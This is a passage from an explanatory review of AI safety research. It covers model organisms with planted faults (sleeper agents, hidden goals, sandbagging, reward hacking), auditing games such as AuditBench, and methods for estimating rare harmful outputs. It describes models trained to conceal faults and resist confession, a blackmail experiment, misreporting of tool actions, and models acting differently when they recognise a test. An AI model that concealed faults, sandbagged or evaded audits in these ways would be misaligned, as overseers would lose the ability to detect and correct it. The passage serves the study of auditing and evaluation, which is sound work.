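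A more direct test of the premise about durability would be to teach a second copy of Kimi the same behaviour by demonstration, then give both copies the same safety training, including some unmonitored sessions. If the second copy lost the behaviour first, organisms like the sleeper agents would be too easy a test of safety training.

### The same training on different faults

Even with the recipe held fixed, results for one fault can be a poor predictor of results for another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give consistent answers, for example across several attempts at a question or several wordings of it. Developers like these methods because they need few human labels. Africa and Mani applied seven of them to 108 organisms, which covered seven base models and four kinds of fault.

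Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment. The best methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. But the training more often raised sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, than lowered it. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. The training had little effect on a fourth fault, reliance on misleading patterns in the data.

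Some methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. This selection provably increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method picks the best of three. If sycophantic answers always score highest, the method picks one 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. If they always score lowest, it picks one only when all three are sycophantic, which happens 0.4³ = 6% of the time.

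Selection explained only part of the results, since fine-tuning on the model's own unselected answers accounted for much of the reduction in the other faults. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary with a prompt's wording and strengthens those that are coherent and stable. If natural faults are more coherent than installed ones, tests on model organisms would make this kind of training look safer than it is.

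### The criticism that the demonstrations are contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were excited by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

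Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretations. They point to a well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee. The researchers who ran it acknowledged that their scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. Such a scenario shows that a model can produce blackmail, but little about how often it would do so in a less contrived situation. In another experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers and reported that the models did so, which may show only that models follow instructions.

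These are strong objections to claims about what models tend to do. They have less force against *Sleeper Agents*, which mainly tested what happens once a model has the fault. Hubinger said explicitly that the team had not studied how likely a model was to have it. An installed fault is contrived by design, but in a test of safety training that is a problem only if the contrivance affects how durable the fault is. The Llama replication shows that it can.

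*Training Natural Schemers* addresses some of the criticism. It has a control model, counts how often the behaviour occurs, and uses ordinary business rules instead of melodramatic scenarios. But Mitrani Hadida and colleagues picked traits they expected to produce the behaviour, and for each task they chose the wording that produced the most transcripts of the kind they were looking for. Their result shows that this kind of training can amplify scheming, but gives little indication of how often it would.

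Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as if they had intentions, and compare them to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. Filan had raised a similar comparison with Hubinger the year before. Hubinger agreed that the sleeper agent might still just be following an instruction to deceive, but pointed out that editing its written reasoning changed its behavior, so the reasoning was at least part of the cause. The security holes in the model's code are equally dangerous to someone who runs it whether the model is deceiving them or playing a part.

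## Model organisms as tests of auditing methods

Researchers use auditing games to test claims such as "this audit would find a hidden goal if the model had one". In these games, one team trains a fault into a model, and investigators who don't know what the fault is try to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the result is little evidence of how well they would find other faults. Tests with human investigators are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

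### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used 14 faults, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They made four versions of each:

1. Install the fault with either 3,000 conversations that show it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
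2. Attack the model with prompts designed to make it confess, and rewrite the confessions to take out whatever gives the fault away.
3. Train the model on the rewritten answers. For half of the models, use a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.
4. Give the model to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with it and may have one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, the investigator lists ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them is right.

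The investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 tool set-ups. With chat alone, it found the fault in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many openings for a text, then returned the target model's continuations.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents without the KTO penalty for confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with it. On document-trained models, the penalty lowered the best tool's success rate only from 86.6% to 82.6%, but on conversation-trained models it removed most of that tool's advantage over chat. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the models on how often they showed their faults, so part of these differences may be due to some faults being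 more visible.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on the models trained with KTO. Someone who had tested the tools only on the easiest group would have recommended them, even though they made audits of the harder models less successful.

A low score can also be the investigator's fault. One audited model cheats at impossible programming problems. A tool found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used this evidence better.

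### Counting false alarms

All 56 models have a fault, and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates therefore measure sensitivity, but not how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that has none.

The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested for false alarms. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) and three that were harmless. It also gave models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The investigators had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin.

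Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The test was demanding because the team that built the models was trying to defeat the investigators, but five models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate error rates.

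### Traces that give a planted fault away

*Three types of model organism* lists AuditBench among its worst-case organisms, which are supposed to be harder than the real problem. Training a model not to confess makes the investigator's job harder, but, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, the training that installs the fault may make it easier. Companies train their models on very varied data, whereas organisms are usually trained briefly on one subject. Cloud and Slocum's *narrow finetuning is different* (2025) points out that such training leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, which can have odd side effects.

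Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one such side effect. An activation difference is what remains after subtracting the original model's activations from the organism's on the same text. They averaged it over 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fault:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

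Here hⱼ is the activation at the middle layer for the j-th token, and they used only the first five tokens of each text. They turned δ into words with the logit lens and a related technique. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, to activations from an earlier layer. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the resulting words included "stocks", "high" and "investments". They also added δ to the activations while the organism was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats then wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

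They gave these results to an AI investigator and tested it on 33 organisms. With five prompts, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An investigator without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The 91% includes fairly vague answers, such as recognising that the training was about baking cakes without naming any of the false facts it taught. The investigator got a high grade for detail on 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% without the activation differences.

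Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cake-related text. When they undid the change along δ, the organisms predicted their own training documents less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. A method that relies on such traces to find faults could therefore do very well on organisms but miss a fault that arose during ordinary training.

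Some model organisms reveal their hidden faults even in plain text. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined 18,584 completions from smaller AuditBench models that had learned their faults from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Of these completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of those, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of that 41% also described the hidden fault as fact. These figures imply that about one completion in 32 revealed the fault when the prompt gave no reason to. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the main results came from the larger Llama models, and that an unusual chat format probably explained some other problems Arcadia Alignment had found in the smaller ones.

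An obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated document for every ten about the fault weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, their investigator could no longer reliably identify even the subject. In one model, however, the mixing also weakened the fault itself, because the model learned the false facts less well.

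Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested their method on organisms diluted in this way. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Some of the organisms hinted at a secret word without stating it, and 90% of their training data was general chat. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Activations can therefore reveal something about a diluted organism, though the oracle usually failed.

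*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may just reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. So even a correct answer may contain nothing an investigator couldn't have learned by reading the text directly.

### Sixty-one organisms with matched faults

Comparisons between training methods are misleading if some faults are easier to find only because the model shows them more often. Szablewski and colleagues largely avoided this problem by adjusting training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military conversation. They built 61 organisms from two models of about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods.

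Six of the methods trained a finished model further. The seventh reran one of the model's original training stages after rewriting or adding to the data, which is closer to how a fault might arise at a company. The researchers could do this with OLMo, one of the two models, because its training data is public. The stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

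Organisms made this way were generally the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and with steering, whichever quirk they had. The pattern did not hold for the logit lens on the Italian food quirk.

The researchers made 96 more models by distillation, training a clean model of the other family on an organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained organisms. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher organism had learned its quirk through DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the training data for directly trained organisms has an unnatural style that makes the quirk easier to detect, whereas a student's training data contains the quirk only among its teacher's normal answers.

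Mixing in unrelated data hid the quirk less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Testers therefore can't assume that an organism trained with unrelated data mixed in is a harder test.

The differences between training methods do not seem to be due to chance, since shuffling the order of the training data changed the results very little. The researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, however, and it is less clear that the same differences would appear in large models with dangerous faults. Even so, the spread is already a serious problem for claims about an auditing method, because the same tool could score 41% or 6% depending on how the tester made the organisms.

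### Organisms damaged by their training

Training can also make a fault artificially hard to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two of the cake organisms that stated the false facts equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens produced words related to the quirk less often in the one that repeated itself.

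This kind of damage may have affected the results of an earlier benchmark, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

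When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. A white-box audit can therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to its tools, and showing that the tools helped requires a comparison with an investigator who can only ask questions. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how much each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by three to five points. The logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

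Wang and colleagues used DPO to retrain 80 of the models that gave no explanation. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and another language model could easily tell their written reasoning from that of the model they came from. Retraining repaired much of this damage. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens's results tended to improve. Damage to the organisms may therefore explain part of the logit lens's poor result, although the correlation doesn't establish this.

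They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms. The logit lens worked better on organisms that scored higher on a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76) and on a conversation test (0.61).

### How far the two findings conflict

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made a quirk harder to read, but Wang and colleagues found that model organisms closer to the original model were often easier to read.

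| | Szablewski and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an organism realistic | It acquired the fault in a plausible way | It otherwise behaves like the original model |
| Tools behind the finding | Activation oracles and steering | Logit lens |
| Finding | More realistic organisms were often harder to read | More realistic organisms were often easier to read |
| Type of evidence | Comparison of training methods, with the quirk equally frequent | Correlation across 19 of the same organisms |

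"Realistic" can mean that a model acquired its fault in a plausible way or that the model is otherwise undamaged, and a model can meet either condition without the other. Separating these meanings resolves most of the conflict. Both findings could also be true of the same organism, since narrow training may leave a trace that reveals the fault while damage to the model makes its activations harder to read.

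In these 19 organisms, DPO preserved more general ability than training on example answers or documents did. Given Wang and colleagues' correlation, DPO organisms should therefore be easier to read with the logit lens, but the organisms made by rerunning OLMo's DPO stage were among the hardest for activation oracles. An organism that is hard for one tool may therefore be easy for another, and there may be no worst-case organism for auditing methods in general.

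Wang and colleagues' own model organisms also show no consistent relationship between how capable a model is and how much of its bias an audit reveals. They trained three biases into a model answering medical questions and audited 163 versions. Among versions that favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, a variant of the logit lens revealed less of the bias in those that were better at conversation (a correlation of −0.40). Among versions that favoured low doses for Asian patients, it revealed more in those with better medical accuracy (0.49).

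The two groups that studied mixing most closely give opposite advice. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the fault. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because it made their organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Their organisms had almost no readable trace to begin with, so mixing had little to fix. It seems sensible to measure the trace first, mix in other data only if there is one, and then check how the mixing changed the model.

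### Trying a method on natural faults

However carefully researchers build an organism, it can't prove that a method works on faults nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both kinds. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small, randomly chosen share p of the trainable weights change. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should need less training to do it everywhere. They measure

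R = (behaviour score after training a share p of the weights) / (behaviour score after training all of them)

and compare R with its value for models or behaviours where they expect nothing hidden.

The researchers began with five model organisms, each paired with a control model trained without the fault. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the organisms from the controls, but limited fine-tuning separated all five pairs. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on. The researchers had picked those seven partly because they showed their faults clearly, so they may have been easy cases.

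Then they studied faults that nobody had installed on purpose. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two others, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses distress in long conversations. Training 15% to 25% of the weights was enough to bring this out fully in Gemma, but not in two comparison models.

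This is better evidence of transfer than a planted fault can give, but it covers only two natural faults, both of which other researchers had already found. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. The comparison within Qwen has another weakness, because the model's safety training probably discourages recommending hard drugs, and that alone could slow the learning. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

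### Checks before trusting an organism

These experiments suggest five checks that testers can make before they use an organism to judge an auditing method.

| Check | How to make it | Risk of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is present and appears when it should | Measure how often it appears with and without its trigger, and match the rates between organisms | A more visible fault makes a method look better |
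| The model is otherwise intact | Compare its knowledge, conversation, instruction-following and written reasoning with the original's | Damage hides the fault or distracts the investigator |
| Training left no obvious trace | Read activation differences on unrelated text, and look for training material in unprompted output | The method detects the training instead of the fault |
| There are harmless models to compare it with | Train copies without the fault, give some of them odd habits, and don't tell the investigator which is which | Nobody counts false alarms |
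| The result holds for other recipes | Repeat it with other training methods, other base models and distilled students | The score reflects one way of making organisms |

A general-knowledge test is not enough for the second check. Arcadia Alignment found that most of the organisms it examined still did well on such a test but had become worse at following instructions. A critic replied that some of this decline is expected, since a model trained to speak poetically will follow precise instructions less well. Testers therefore need to separate changes that are part of the fault from unrelated damage.

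Wang and colleagues offer a cheap repair for damaged organisms, which is to average the organism's weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_organism

At q = 0.8, a model organism biased towards aggressive treatment of young patients showed the bias about as often as before, while its medical accuracy and written reasoning moved back towards the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to use.

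If the organisms pass these checks, a successful audit supports a claim such as "with this much effort, the method finds these kinds of fault, installed in these ways, 60% of the time, and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models". To credit a white-box tool with the success, the tester must also show that an investigator with the same budget but without the tool does worse. A failed audit can support a stronger conclusion, because missing even one fault in an intact organism disproves the claim that the method would find any hidden fault.

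A developer who audits a new model and finds nothing has to decide which detection rate to assume. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of faults, the overall rate for AuditBench's best tool, finding nothing lowers that chance to 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest group of models, the chance falls only to 8%. Nobody yet knows which group's faults a natural fault would resemble, so a cautious developer would report the 8%.

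## Claims about how often a model fails

A successful attack can't refute the claim that a model fails in fewer than one conversation in a million. It shows that at least one attack available to the tester makes the model fail, but not how often real users would trigger that failure.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million. At a billion queries a day, the expected number of dangerous answers is

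10^9 × 10^-7 = 100 a day

If a company used the same model for an internal tool with 1,000 queries a day, it would expect one failure about every 27 years. A tester who found a prompt that triggers the failure would report the same result for the chatbot and the internal tool. The tester would also report the same result if the true rate were one in 10^15, at which even the chatbot would fail only once in about 2,700 years.

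Choosing difficult prompts is enough to make a measured failure rate unrepresentative of real use, even without a stronger attacker. OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", taken largely from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and says in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that the error rates are not representative of average use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.4's error rates both on challenging prompts and in real use.

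| Type of content | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Unsafe answers in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | about 1,200 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0390% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.1102% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% | – |

No single factor converts the first column into the second. For non-violent wrongdoing, the difficult prompts produced no unsafe answers, while real users got about 11 in every 100,000.

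### When one failure is enough

Sometimes a developer can act on a failure without knowing how often it occurs. If a failure appears in a few thousand ordinary prompts, it will almost certainly recur in a service that handles a billion queries a day.

The failure rate in ordinary use also matters less when attackers search for prompts that work. Suppose somebody posts a prompt online that works 20% of the time, and 1,000 people a day try it. They would get about 200 dangerous answers a day, twice as many as the chatbot's ordinary users get by accident.

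A single failure may also be intolerable. Over five years, the internal tool would have a 17% chance of at least one failure, which might be acceptable if the failure is a rude answer but not if it is an irreversible disaster.

In all three cases, the failure must be one that a realistic user or attacker can reach.

In other cases the developer needs to estimate the failure rate, and random testing is a slow way to do it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, a tester would need about 30 million random queries without a failure.

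### Extrapolating from the worst results in a small sample

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if every query in a small test gets a refusal, some come closer to working than others, and this can help predict what will happen with many more queries. The method is as follows:

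1. Draw a sample of queries from the expected use and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. The score there gives the forecast for the highest p among n queries.

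The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. In an invented example, suppose the highest p is 10^-8 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and under this assumption it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10^-2 for 10,000 queries and 10^-1 for 100,000.

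They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

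Forecasts based on 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20, for the chance that at least one query would produce the target answer. That chance could be high even when each query was unlikely to work.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computing but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key term. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5.

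They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and their tests covered at most three. They also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the sample, which rules out attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's answers.

### Using an altered model to measure the original

Sampling thousands of answers to every query is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They use activation steering to make a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the change:

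estimated rate = average of h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the steered model. If half the steered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely under steering, the estimate for the original model is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

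The steered model is a relaxed adversary, but after the correction its failures are evidence about ordinary use. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, each estimate applies to only one query, and small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to 19%.

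Mistakes by the judge matter more as failures get rarer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but answered 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would record at least one failure for 63% of requests over that many attempts. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Supporting a claim about a rate of one in a million requires a judge whose false alarms are rarer than that.

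*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises another problem with importance sampling: it deliberately causes many failures during the test, which could be dangerous if the model can act in the world. The paper instead proposes fine-tuning agents so that forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues become more accurate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without building an altered one, and devote more of the budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

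### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Importance sampling returns zero if it never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that could work without finding one. They fed random strings of various kinds to three small models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. To learn the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs. They picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

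Their main internal method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works like this:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations.
2. Split each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else, so that the parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations.
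4. Calculate the share of these that would make the model choose the target token.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, in which case some of the combinations could never occur.

QLD beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token. Wu and Hilton still favour more work on internal methods because some failures are practically impossible to find by search, such as one that depends on the hash of the input. An internal estimate would also supply the probability needed for Hubinger's pseudo-inputs. Developers could train a model to lower the estimate without first finding an input that makes the model fail.

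Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a new internal method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of eight stages has a 10% chance given the one before, the event has a probability of 10^-8. On the rarest tokens, the methods that search for inputs often gave estimates of exactly zero, and QLD tended to guess too high. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD still scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily, as a developer worried about disasters might want.

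Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer would not have. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, have since estimated outputs without any sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success on simple, untrained networks with random weights. The method is still far from working on a chatbot, where a failure may take hundreds of tokens and depend on what a user says next.

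### Replaying real conversations

For more common failures, a developer can measure the rate on real conversations before release. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. A grader model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader counts them in real use, so the developer can check the pre-release forecast.

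The researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave. They fixed the forecasts before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, although they had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
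| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5 without those differences.

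Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in the kinds of content that the challenging prompts also covered, while the challenging prompts predicted seven. But overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave the same as GPT-5.2. An early version of the analysis made replay look better in this comparison because one of GPT-5.2's rates was copied wrongly. Replay was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but a developer can't know in advance which those will be.

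Outside researchers can try the same thing with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found much larger errors for behaviours involving tool use and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

They also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and compared the ranking with one from Petri, an automated stress test built on invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings ordered 53 of 55 pairs of models the same way. A stress test can apparently rank models much as ordinary conversations do, even though it can't measure their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll caution that Petri's scores may largely reflect common faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is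 weak evidence about rare and serious ones.

Replay can't measure those rare failures directly. OpenAI says its version can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 5,000 failures a day. The failure in the opening example is 50 times rarer.

### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

Any measured failure rate will be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Replay reduces this problem because it uses real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests. This is good evidence that replay reduces the problem for ordinary chat with GPT-5.2, but a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2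 missed.

Replay has no comparable way to account for attackers who adapt, because old conversations include attacks on the old model but not the ones people will invent for the new model. Known attacks alone can change the failure rate considerably. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Content that had been rare without an attack, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, became more common. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because the form of a jailbreak triggered refusals.

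Williams and colleagues accept this limit and recommend replay alongside adversarial testing. The two kinds of result should stay separate, because adding attack prompts to the sample would produce a rate that describes neither ordinary users nor attackers. If a tester finds an attack prompt that works, the developer can estimate the harm from how many people are likely to use it and how quickly it could be blocked.

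Monitoring after release can detect attacks that nobody foresaw. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall in the observed rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more.
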